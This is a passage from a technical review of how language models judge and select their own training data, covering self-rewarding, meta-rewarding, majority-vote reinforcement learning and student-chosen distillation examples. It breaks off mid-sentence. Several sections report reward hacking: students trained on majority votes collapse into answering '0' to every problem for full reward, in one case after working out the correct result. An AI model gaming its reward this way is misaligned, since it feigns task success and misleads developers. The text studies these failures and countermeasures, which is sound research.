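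On those prompts, training makes the student less accurate. If it learned to reproduce the kept answers to each prompt exactly, its accuracy on this 30% of prompts would fall from 20% to 10% after one round and to about 1% after two. Its average accuracy over all prompts would go from 48% to 73% and then to 70%, so a developer watching only the average would see a large gain and a small dip. The judge also gets worse, with a $J$ of −0.8 on the 30% after the first round, because it now repeats the wrong answer nine times in ten. With reinforcement learning, the sign condition of Rad and colleagues implies the same decline if it applies to each prompt separately.

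Repeating the same kind of check makes the verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more correct. If the judge solved each problem many times and accepted only its most common answer, the pooled $J$ would rise from 0.34 to 0.53, while $J$ on the 30% would fall from −0.25 to −0.75. Checking with a different method, such as adding 29 back to 77, can avoid the habitual mistake, provided the student doesn't make a matching mistake with that method.

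### Preference for its own text

Self-preference means that a judge favours text it wrote. Part of this preference can be justified. Suppose a student judges its own answers, 60% of which are correct, and another model's answers, 30% of which are correct. If it accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them, it will accept 52% of its own answers and 31% of the other model's. This 21-point gap reflects only the difference in quality.

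The student is biased if the rate at which it accepts right answers, or wrong ones, depends on which model wrote them. If it accepted 40% of its own wrong answers and still only 10% of the other model's, it would accept 64% of its own answers overall, and bias would account for 12 points of the 33-point gap in acceptance between the two models. A test for bias therefore has to use the same prompts for both models and compare acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers.

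The re-solving judge would fail that test even if it could not recognise its own writing. On the difficult 30% of prompts, it accepts 45% of its own wrong answers but almost none of the wrong answers from a model whose mistakes are scattered. Paraphrasing the answers to disguise their origin would make no difference, because the bias comes from the answer itself.

A student that accepts most of its own errors does not necessarily favor its own work. LLaMA-2 13B approved nearly all of its own wrong solutions in the self-correction experiments, but it may have been just as lenient with solutions from other sources. Comparisons with another model also depend on that model's ability, because judges catch fewer of a stronger model's errors. A student might accept more wrong answers from itself than from a weaker model because its own mistakes are subtler.

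### Rounds in which the student also judges better

If a student judged better as it learned to answer better, each round of training would give the next round better data. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues tried this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is far larger than the students usual in distillation. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times, with a maximum score of five. The average scores determined the preference pairs.

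The first round of self-judging used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. With GPT-4 as the grader, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. It improved on most kinds of instruction, but not on mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. This fits the marking scheme, which gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A model can recognise a clearer explanation without being able to find the error in a calculation.

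The experiment relied on outside judgment more than its title suggests. The examples of judging came from human rankings, and the model's own written evaluations entered the training set only when they ranked the responses in the same order as people had. Claude 2 compared the model's responses every 200 steps to help decide when to stop each round of preference training. A developer who leaves out these precautions may not get the same results.

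Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, brought the idea to a smaller model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. They argued that self-rewarding trains a model to respond but not to judge, so the gains soon run out. Their remedy was to have the model judge its own judgments:

1. The model writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and marks every response 11 times.
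2. For each prompt, it takes the response whose marks vary most and compares the judgments of that response two at a time, in both orders.
3. These comparisons produce a ranking. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair that trains the model to judge, alongside the usual pairs of responses.

The first two rounds used both kinds of pair, and the last two used only pairs of responses. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length. GPT-4 again did the grading.

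| | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training as a judge | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The full method gained 14 points, and plain self-rewarding gained 10. The difference appears mainly in the fourth round, when the plain version had almost stopped improving. This supports Wu and colleagues' diagnosis, although it is a single comparison on one benchmark.

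Their method is better suited to correcting erratic judgments than consistent errors. If the model gives a faulty response five out of five all 11 times, the method will normally choose another response for training the judge, because the scores don't vary. If the scores do vary, the same model decides which judgment is better, and it may make the same mistake again.

The model favoured length both when judging responses and when comparing judgments. Wu and colleagues had to correct for this with fixed rules. For example, they chose the shortest of the responses with marks near the top as the better response in the pair.

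### When a model's own signals disagree

A model trained on preference pairs has a second way of ranking responses. Training on pairs raises the probability of the preferred responses relative to a reference model, usually the model before training, so the size of the rise can serve as a score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{trained}}(y) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(y)\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{reference}}$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to response $y$ for the same prompt, and $\beta$ is a constant. The full expression has another term, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

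*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared this score with the written verdicts of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model over three rounds of self-rewarding. The two disagreed on 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% of the pairs the model had just trained on, and on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of new pairs.

Two coin flips would also disagree half the time. If the two signals are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share

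$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(b-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

of pairs. This equals one half only if at least one of the signals is at chance. Two signals that were each right 70% of the time would disagree on 42% of pairs.

The disagreement on pairs from the previous round is more worrying, because training should have brought the score close to the earlier model's labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may have become a better judge, which would mean it had trained on poor labels, or that its judging may not have improved. Neither explanation is a good reason to let a 7B model continue unsupervised.

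They therefore trained the model to make the two signals agree and used only the pairs on which the signals agreed. They report a 14% improvement in length-adjusted win rate on the benchmark that Wu and colleagues used. Requiring agreement can remove arbitrary labels, but both signals come from the same parameters, so they can agree on a wrong label.

### The 50% condition

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, by Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), includes a theorem about when repeated self-labelling should work. It concerns a reward model that labels answers as good or bad, keeps the labels it is confident about and retrains on them. The theorem concludes that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, under two assumptions:

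- The first reward model is right more than half the time.
- In every round, more than half of its confident labels are right.

A two-way label must be right more than 50% of the time to be better than guessing. Below 50%, a developer would get more correct labels by reversing every one.

The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because it assumes that the confident labels are reliable in every round, which is what a developer needs to find out. The proof also relies on the idea that retraining on mostly correct labels reinforces correct predictions, but it reinforces wrong ones too. A reward model that is 70% accurate and is retrained on labels that are 60% correct meets both conditions and could still get worse. The conditions also concern averages. In the re-solving example, 71% of the kept answers are correct, yet the student unlearns the right answer on 30% of prompts.

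In the experiments, the method worked well. Huang and colleagues gave each reward model 15% of the human labels and let it label the rest. These are some of the results, as the share of pairs in which the model ranked the better answer higher:

| Model and dataset | 15% of labels | After self-labelling | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, assistant dialogues | 56.0% | 68.1% | 68.0% |
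| Llama 3 8B, assistant dialogues | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Stack Overflow | 65.1% | 69.2% | 68.7% |

Mistral improved from a start only six points above chance. The published results don't test whether the threshold is where the theory predicts, because no model in them starts below 50%. Most of the gain came in the first round of self-labelling. The second round helped least and made Llama 2 13B worse on UltraFeedback.

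The reward models also had an advantage over a student that judges itself. They labelled answers that people or other models had written, so their mistakes in judging didn't have to coincide with the writers' mistakes.

### When agreement becomes the reward

In majority-vote training, the student answers a prompt many times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Every attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1. This method uses the re-solving judge with many attempts in reinforcement learning, where the student's answers change the judge at every step.

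Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 16 prompts per step and 32 answers to each. At its peak, the method roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on unseen competition problems for each of three training sets. On two of the sets, its best scores matched those achieved by training with true answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. The student improved on it for about 400 to 600 steps and reached around three quarters of the final performance of training with true answers. Then its accuracy collapsed as its reward jumped towards the maximum and its outputs moved far from the base model's. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Training on the easier MATH problems for more than two passes ended in a similar collapse.

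The reward explains why this can happen. In the re-solving example, the student's most common answer to every prompt has a 60% share, so its average reward under majority voting is 0.6. If the student settled on one answer per prompt, its reward would be 1 and its accuracy 70%. It would get the same reward by answering 0 to every prompt, but its accuracy would be close to zero. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, learning one answer for everything is easier than learning to solve them.

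A student trained on only the 30 problems of a competition exam became consistent without losing accuracy. The researchers think the votes on such a small set soon become unanimous. At that point, every attempt earns the same reward and the updates stop.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found the same failure in smaller models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions with majority-vote rewards. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They print two of its answers from step 846. One question asks how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration, and the student's working reaches the correct result, 68.4 grams of sugar. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel under friction, and the working again reaches the correct result, the driving torque divided by the friction constant. Both times,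 the student then gives 0 as its final answer and earns the full reward.

The student's working suggests that it could still solve these problems and had learned only to ignore its solution. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested with majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B held up, on both mathematics and science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. The amount of mathematics in a model's earlier training seems to matter more here than the model's size. When Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on worked reasoning, majority-vote training helped it too.

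Rewarding the working as well as the answer is an obvious countermeasure. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already pointed out that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. At each step of a solution, their method measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer reached in its attempts. In correct solutions, the model tended to favour the solution's own answer early and keep favouring it, so the method rewards that pattern. Trained this way, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on a set of competition problems, about the same as the 51.8% it scored when trained with true answers.

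The method can't help a student whose attempts all give the answer 0, because there are no other answers to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a reward for exploring less probable steps, which is meant to keep the attempts varied. A consistent error is harder to guard against. A student that always fails to subtract the borrowed ten may move toward 77 as steadily as a better student moves toward 67.

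### Why wrong votes can still teach

Majority-vote training does less damage in its early stages than it would if each prompt developed on its own, since every prompt with a wrong majority would then get worse from the first step. Rahman and colleagues tested a similar case by replacing the true answers to some prompts with the student's own most common wrong answer. With 30% of the answers replaced, test scores in most settings stayed close to those from clean training. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% replaced, but the Llama models degraded once 50% were replaced.

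Wilson, Huang and Huang offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026). The student's outputs on different prompts don't change independently, because every prompt updates the same parameters. In their measurements on three small models, training on a prompt accounted for less than 1% of the change in the student's output on that prompt, and the rest of the batch accounted for the remainder. A wrong vote therefore does harm mainly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as other wrong votes.

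Their argument compares two updates computed from the same answers. One uses majority votes as labels and the other uses true answers:

1. The two updates differ only through the prompts whose majority answer is wrong.
2. That difference has two parts. One lies along the true update and makes the step shorter or longer. The other is at right angles to it and sends the student elsewhere, so it is the harmful part.
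3. The contributions of different prompts to the true update share a direction, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to the number of prompts, $B$.
4. If the harmful contributions share no direction, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with $\sqrt{B}$.

The size of the harmful part relative to the true update, $R$, is then given by

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

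where $\varepsilon$ is the share of prompts with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one prompt's harmful and true contributions, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far each kind shares a direction across prompts. Suppose that 30% of majorities are wrong, the two sizes are equal, $\rho_g$ is 0.02 and $\rho_e$ is zero. The harmful part is then 48% as large as the true update in a batch of 16 prompts, 22% in a batch of 256 and 12% in a batch of 1,024. If $\rho_e$ is above zero, $R$ levels off instead, and no batch is large enough to remove the harm.

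Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For mathematics problems, $\rho_e$ was about as low as for random rewards. They also estimated the cosine between the average update under each reward and the average true update. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for an unrelated one and negative for an opposing one. For majority voting, the estimates for all five models were within 0.02 of 1. These are some of the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

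| Reward | Labels that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, reversed for the longest correct and shortest wrong answers | 20% | 0.29 |
| The same rule, applied more widely | 31% | −0.13 |
| Vote for the most confident answer | 23% | 0.98 |
| Length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. The comparison between the two kinds of reversal is the most informative because it changes the pattern of the errors but not their number. It also shows why Wu and colleagues needed their length rules. A judge that favours long answers makes the same error on every prompt, so adding more prompts won't average it out.

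### Short runs and long ones

A good direction at one step doesn't guarantee a good result after many steps. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps, once with majority votes and once with true answers. On 500 competition problems, the accuracy of a single attempt rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts rose by only 2.6 points with votes, but by 9.9 with true answers. Self-labelling therefore produced 90% of the single-attempt gain from true answers and about a quarter of the majority-answer gain. It mostly taught the student to give on the first attempt an answer that it already gave most often. Qi and colleagues found much the same over three rounds of self-judging.

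The votes did correct some wrong majorities, though. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the base model's most common answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. The student had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other prompts. The re-solving example leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

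The results on collapse come from longer training. The runs that support the optimistic view ended after 20 steps of 256 prompts each, or 5,120 prompts in total. The student of Shafayat and colleagues peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 prompts and only then started to fail. In the majority-vote run, the student's outputs became sharply more random after step 15, and the share with a readable answer fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20. Wilson and colleagues don't analyse the later steps. These changes may be harmless, but the collapsed student of Shafayat and colleagues also wrote nearly random text.

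Their theory suggests how averaging might fail. Once several prompts have 0 as their majority answer, the student earns a reward for the same behaviour on each. The errors then share a direction, and every update makes 0 a more common answer to the remaining prompts. No one has yet measured $\rho_e$ throughout a collapse to confirm this. Wilson and colleagues found that errors accumulated slightly faster over nine early steps than unrelated errors would.

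Batch size and repetition also differ between the experiments. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared direction of the true contributions starts to dominate in batches of around 40 to 50 prompts, but Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step. If Rahman and colleagues used their usual batch of 64, the 3B student had gone through its 1,024 questions about 30 times by step 500. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when the student revisits the same prompts, because the same wrong votes return each time. But repetition can't explain the collapse on DAPO, which began before the student had seen every problem once.

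Training that starts in nearly the right direction can also collapse. Rewarding a student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for its own confidence gave a cosine between 0.90 and 0.97 with that direction, depending on whether the calculation accounted for length. Rahman and colleagues found that this kind of reward led to collapse in every setting they tried.

The two groups disagree about keeping the labels fixed as a remedy. Shafayat and colleagues labelled the data once, by majority vote of the base model, and kept those labels throughout. Training remained stable and did about as well as with fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the true update. Both can be right, because fixed labels protect a long run by not following the student as it drifts towards a single answer, while fresh votes make better use of a short run.

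Shafayat and colleagues also kept their student from collapsing in two other ways. One was to stop training at the peak, which they could find with labels for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170. The other was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they picked without labels, using the share of votes that went to the most common answer. The student then trained for three passes without collapsing.

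For a short run on a large and varied set of prompts, a developer can tolerate a fair number of wrong votes. Filtered fine-tuning on a small set is closer to the re-solving example, since the student trains on the same kept mistakes in every pass. In either case, reading the wrong majority answers in a labelled sample is useful because it shows whether the errors are related. Training on a misread number, a missing step and a bad estimate probably won't reinforce any single error, but if the student forgets the borrowed ten in every subtraction, its wrong votes all reinforce that mistake.

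## Letting the student choose the examples that suit it

A student that forgets the borrowed ten in every subtraction can't judge whether 96 − 29 is 67 or 77, but it may still help choose among several correct solutions that reach 67. Its probabilities can show which solution is closest to the way it already works, and so which one it can probably learn from most easily.

This second decision matters because the strongest teacher doesn't always produce the best student. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the answers. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than the 405B version. GPT models graded the students and may have favored longer answers,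 so part of the difference may be style. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to compatibility between teacher and student, which they measure by how low a probability the student assigns to the teacher's answers.

### From probabilities to a score

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with $m$ tokens, the student's mean log-probability is

$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

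Perplexity is $\exp(-\ell)$. The student can compute either in one pass over the answer, without generating any text. Dividing by $m$ is necessary because each additional token lowers the total probability, which would otherwise put long answers at a disadvantage.

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, based a selection method called GRAPE on this idea:

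1. Collect several answers to each instruction, from different models or from existing datasets.
2. Compute the probability that the untrained student gives each answer.
3. Keep the most probable answer to each instruction and fine-tune on it as usual.

GRAPE never discards an instruction. It only chooses among the answers to each one.

An older method, described by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Selective Reflection-Tuning*, lets the student choose between an existing example and a teacher's revision of it. The first choice uses the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score:

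$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

If the answer has a perplexity of 8 on its own and 4 when the instruction comes first, its IFD is 0.5. A higher score means that the instruction helps the student less in predicting the answer, which Li and colleagues interpret as difficulty. The reversed score is $\text{PPL}(x \mid y')/\text{PPL}(x)$, where $x$ is the instruction and $y'$ is the answer inside a request to guess the instruction. It is low when the student can easily infer the instruction from the answer. When the teacher revises the instruction, the student keeps the version with the higher IFD, and when the teacher revises the answer, the student keeps the version with the lower reversed score.

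A 7B model trained on the teacher's revisions of all 52,002 examples in the Alpaca dataset won 77.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers. With only the 37,114 examples the student selected, the win rate was 79.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be chance. The gain was clearer with the WizardLM dataset, from 78.9% to 83.5%.

Neither score measures correctness. Solutions A and C to the pens problem differ in a single digit, so the student could predict the question from either one about equally well.

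### Four answers to the pens problem

Suppose a teacher wrote solutions A to D, and the student usually leaves out the borrowed ten. The student gives most tokens a probability of 90%, but in B this drops to 85% because it uses B's route through 80 + 16 less often. It gives the correct 6 in 67 only 5%, because it is more likely to write a 7. D's two strange digits, the 8 in 86 and the 1 in 19, get 2% each. B has 40 tokens, and the other solutions have 20 each.

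| Solution | Final answer | Total log-probability | Mean log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 67 | −5.0 | −0.25 | 1.28 |
| B, through 80 + 16 | 67 | −9.3 | −0.23 | 1.26 |
| C, forgets the borrowed ten | 77 | −2.1 | −0.11 | 1.11 |
| D, two errors that cancel | 67 | −12.6 | −0.63 | 1.88 |

The student chooses C because C differs from A only at the step where the student makes the same mistake. But it ranks D last, so its probabilities do contain some information about errors: they penalise mistakes the student wouldn't make, while favouring those it would. Likelihood is therefore weak evidence of correctness, as the matrix experiment of Feng and colleagues also suggested.

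If a check against an answer key removes C first, the student chooses B, which is correct. But B beats A only because averaging over 40 tokens reduces the effect of B's one improbable digit. If B were 20 tokens long, its mean would be −0.30 and the student would choose A.

### What GRAPE gained

The first GRAPE experiment used about 80,800 instructions in mathematics, coding and logic. Six models supplied roughly ten extra answers to each, and a check of the final answers removed invalid ones before the student chose. GRAPE's competitors were the original dataset, answers from Llama 3.1 405B alone, and a random selection three times as large. These are average scores over mathematics and coding tests:

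| Student | Original data | 405B answers only | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The reported gain for Qwen over the original data is probably too high. Qwen has the same two TheoremQA scores as the 3B Llama in the published table, 14.6 and 10.5, which looks like a copying error. Without that test, the gain shrinks from 11.6 points to 7.4. The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, a random selection of correct answers no larger than GRAPE's.

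A second experiment compared GRAPE with random choice, but did not check whether the answers were correct. It used 350,400 instructions from two public training collections, with about three answers each. Many of these answers had already won a preference comparison, so the pool was probably good. GRAPE beat random choice by 3.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.8 for Mistral 7B and 2.5 for Qwen2.5 7B. It gained about four points on competition mathematics for each student, but at most 1.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The baseline labelled "Highest" in the table, which apparently chooses the least probable answers, did worse than random choice for all three students.

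### When the whole-solution score misleads

The answers in GRAPE's experiments were fairly short. Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal Is in the Steps*, tested the same score on reasoning of more than 12,000 tokens. Three teachers (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) solved 817 mathematics problems, and only solutions with the correct final answer entered the pool. Each selection rule then chose one solution per problem. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests:

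| Selection | Qwen2.5 7B student | Qwen2.5 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| Random | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Highest whole-solution score | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Highest local score | 44.0% | 72.6% |

For the 32B student, selecting examples by the whole-solution score gave results 1.9 points worse than random choice. That gap is small enough that four more correct answers on one of the seven tests, the 30-problem AIME 2025, would close it. The local score's 7.5-point lead over random choice is much harder to explain by chance.

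The whole-solution score did work when all the solutions came from one teacher. Training on the most probable third of QwQ-32B's solutions raised the 7B student's score from 35.3% to 38.2%, while training on the least probable third lowered it to 32.0%, even though those solutions were correct.

Comparing teachers with different habits is difficult because long solutions contain a lot of text that is easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the reasoning, such as repetition. In one solution that states the answer 177 three times, the student gave the last digit a probability of 16% the first time, 90.4% the second and 99.99% the third. After the first time, the student only had to copy the answer, so the higher probabilities don't reflect a more certain calculation. A version of solution C that repeated 77 three times would gain in the same way.

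Filler such as "Okay" and "So" is also easy to predict. It accounted for 42% of the total probability under the whole-solution score and 19% under the local score. A teacher can therefore score high by being wordy. Qwen3-32B had the highest whole-solution score of the three teachers but produced the worst students, while QwQ-32B produced the best.

The local score divides a solution into $p$ steps and shows the student only the question and the $k$ steps before the one it is scoring:

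$$\text{local}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t}\log P_S\big(s_i^{t} \mid x, s_{i-k},\ldots,s_{i-1}, s_i^{<t}\big)$$

Here $|s_i|$ is the number of tokens in step $i$. Each step counts equally, so a long step can't outweigh a short calculation. The student sees only a window of recent steps, so it can't copy a number from far back. Windows of 5% to 25% of the earlier steps gave the correct ranking of the teachers, but larger windows brought back the wrong ranking.

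The method needs one calculation per step instead of one per solution. Just et al. also used another large model to divide the text into steps. The local score is no better at showing whether a solution is correct, since later steps that follow from an early error can still score well.

### Choosing while the teacher writes

A developer who selects only among finished solutions wastes compute on the many that are discarded. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects while the teacher is still writing. The teacher, QwQ-32B, writes up to 16 openings of about 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scores them by perplexity, and the teacher continues only from those the student finds most probable. Later rounds use eight and then four candidates. The student first trains on 3,000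 correct teacher solutions to learn their format. Skipping this stage lowered the final average from 34.9 to 29.1.

The final average over five mathematics tests compares with 29.0 for ordinary distillation and 33.1 for MoRSD, the best rival method, which selects among finished solutions. MoRSD scored higher on OlympiadBench, although the paper claims the best result on every test. A comparison of selection rules is more informative, with the student reaching 34.9 on low-perplexity data, 31.3 on a random selection and 27.9 on high-perplexity data.

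The evidence that early intervention helps is weaker. In a sample of problems, the selected solutions averaged about 5,050 tokens, so with 4,000-token chunks the student can't have made more than one or two choices in most of them.

He and colleagues check the final answer only after the student has chosen. This keeps errors out of the data but can discard problems unnecessarily. In the pens example, the student would choose C and the check would reject it, so the dataset would lose the problem even though A and B were available.

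### Scoring the step that follows the mistake

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, check correctness first. Their method works as follows:

1. The student attempts each problem five times. Problems that it solves every time drop out.
2. The method separates students' stubborn errors, which mostly end in the same wrong answer, from scattered and occasional ones. Each kind gets a different prompt for the teacher.
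3. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes five corrections of a failed attempt, each keeping whatever was right at the start.
4. The method discards every correction with a wrong final answer.
5. The student scores the first eight sentences after its first error by mean log-probability, and the correction with the highest score enters the training set.

On the pens problem, every correction could keep 12 × 8 = 96. One might then explain the borrowing, while another might subtract 30 from 96 and add 1 back. The second may be much closer to how the student usually solves such problems. Choosing it for that reason can't bring back the wrong answer, 77, because none of the remaining candidates ends in 77.

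Choosing from the same sets of correct candidates by this score instead of at random raised the average over five mathematics tests from 76.6% to 79.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 79.0% to 80.0% for DeepSeek-Math 7B. Repeated training runs on a larger version of the data varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so Llama's gain is fairly convincing and DeepSeek-Math's is more modest. Scoring the whole correction gave Llama 77.3%, and scoring a window of only two or four sentences did no better.

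The teacher's writing mattered more than the student's choice of version. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the tailored prompts with a single general one, Llama's average fell to 72.9%.

### Quality, difficulty and the student's level

The three scores so far rank more familiar examples higher. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the preferred difficulty depend on the student. Its data-model compatibility measure combines a quality score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the logarithm of IFD, and the student's capability, estimated from the student's mean log-probability on 100 high-quality examples. The measure blends one formula for weak students with another for strong ones.

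The formulas came from an automated search for the scores that best matched training results across eight students of 1 to 8 billion parameters and five tasks. Their average rank correlation with those results was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the reward model alone and 0.11 for IFD alone. Some of this advantage comes from fitting the formulas to the same students and datasets on which the paper reports the correlations.

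The training results for Qwen2.5 3B show how much each part contributes:

| Training data | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 16.4% | 10.2% |
| All data | 59.8% | 71.0% | 11.4% |
| Random eighth | 57.2% | 64.8% | 10.6% |
| Most difficult eighth | 52.8% | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Highest-quality eighth | 66.8% | 73.4% | 56.8% |
| Most compatible eighth | 67.0% | 75.6% | 66.4% |
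| Most compatible eighth, chosen again each epoch | 68.5% | 79.2% | 69.0% |

Most of the gain over random choice came from the external reward model. The student's part in the measure added little on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but added 9.6 points on MATH. The jump on MATH from 11.4% to 56.8% is suspiciously large to result from removing poorer examples, and may come more from the form of the answers than from the reasoning. Choosing examples again before each epoch (one pass through the data) added about 53% to training time.

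Huang and colleagues also found that weak students did best with difficult, high-quality data, and stronger students with moderately difficult data. Datasets whose answers had higher perplexity given the question tended to produce better results, which is the opposite of the assumption behind GRAPE. The two may be compatible, because the datasets also differed in teacher and quality, whereas GRAPE compares answers to the same question.

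### Correctness first, then fit

The pens example suggests checking correctness by other means before letting the student choose among the remaining answers. The order affects how much data is left. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has four teacher answers, 30% of all answers are correct, and errors are independent. If the student first picks one answer per prompt without regard to correctness, about 300 of its picks will match an answer key. If the key is used to filter the answers first, about 760 prompts will still have at least one correct answer for the student to choose. Both datasets are free of wrong final answers, but the second is two and a half times as large. With a teacher that is right 90% of the time, the gap is much smaller, about 900 against nearly 1,000.

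None of these experiments compares the two orders directly. Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing the second half of the rule, since all their candidates were correct and the student's choice still helped. The results of Just and colleagues show that correct candidates aren't enough if the score rewards wordiness. GRAPE's second experiment shows that a developer can sometimes skip a separate check when earlier selection has already made the pool good, but it doesn't justify skipping the check when 70% of the answers in the pool are wrong.

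For tasks without an answer key, checking correctness requires an external judge that has passed an audit on labelled answers. If the student both checks correctness and selects the examples that suit it, it can accept a wrong answer as correct and then choose it because it is familiar.

### What the student passes over

Favoring familiar text too strongly can hurt the student, because the text to which it assigns the highest probability is usually its own, and it has little to learn from that. In the experiments of He and colleagues, training on the student's own correct solutions gave the lowest perplexity, but the average score was only 24.3, well below that of ordinary distillation. In the experiments of Just and colleagues with long solutions, choosing data by whole-solution score produced a lower training loss but a worse student than choosing it locally.

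The loss is greater when a developer compares scores across prompts. Keeping the most probable tenth of an entire dataset would mostly keep easy problems, whereas choosing the most probable correct answer to each prompt keeps the hard problems and simplifies only their solutions. Zhu and colleagues select the problems that the student fails, but then choose the corrections that are most natural for it.

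A student that chooses among solutions to each prompt can still miss a skill. If it always ranks 96 − 30 + 1 above subtraction with borrowing, it will solve the pens problem but may never learn to borrow, and it could struggle when a problem has no convenient round number. A developer can test borrowing separately and, if the student hasn't learned it, add some correct solutions that use it but that the student ranked low.

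A correctness check can also remove hard problems, because the teacher fails on them more often. On MATH, the test on which both their students scored lowest, Zhu and colleagues' method trailed LEMMA, which also trains on corrected errors, by 2.6 points for Llama and 1.8 for DeepSeek-Math. They suggest that too few of the teacher's answers to difficult problems may have passed the filter. If so, the student had few answers to choose from, and a better selection score wouldn't have helped.

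## When the student writes its own training targets

A student that only chooses among finished solutions depends on what other models wrote. In self-distillation, the student instead learns from a copy of itself, called the self-teacher, whose prompt contains extra material such as a worked solution or an error message.

The method of Zhu, An and colleagues compares the two copies along the supplied solution. Many newer methods compare them along an answer that the student has just written. One of these, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), minimises

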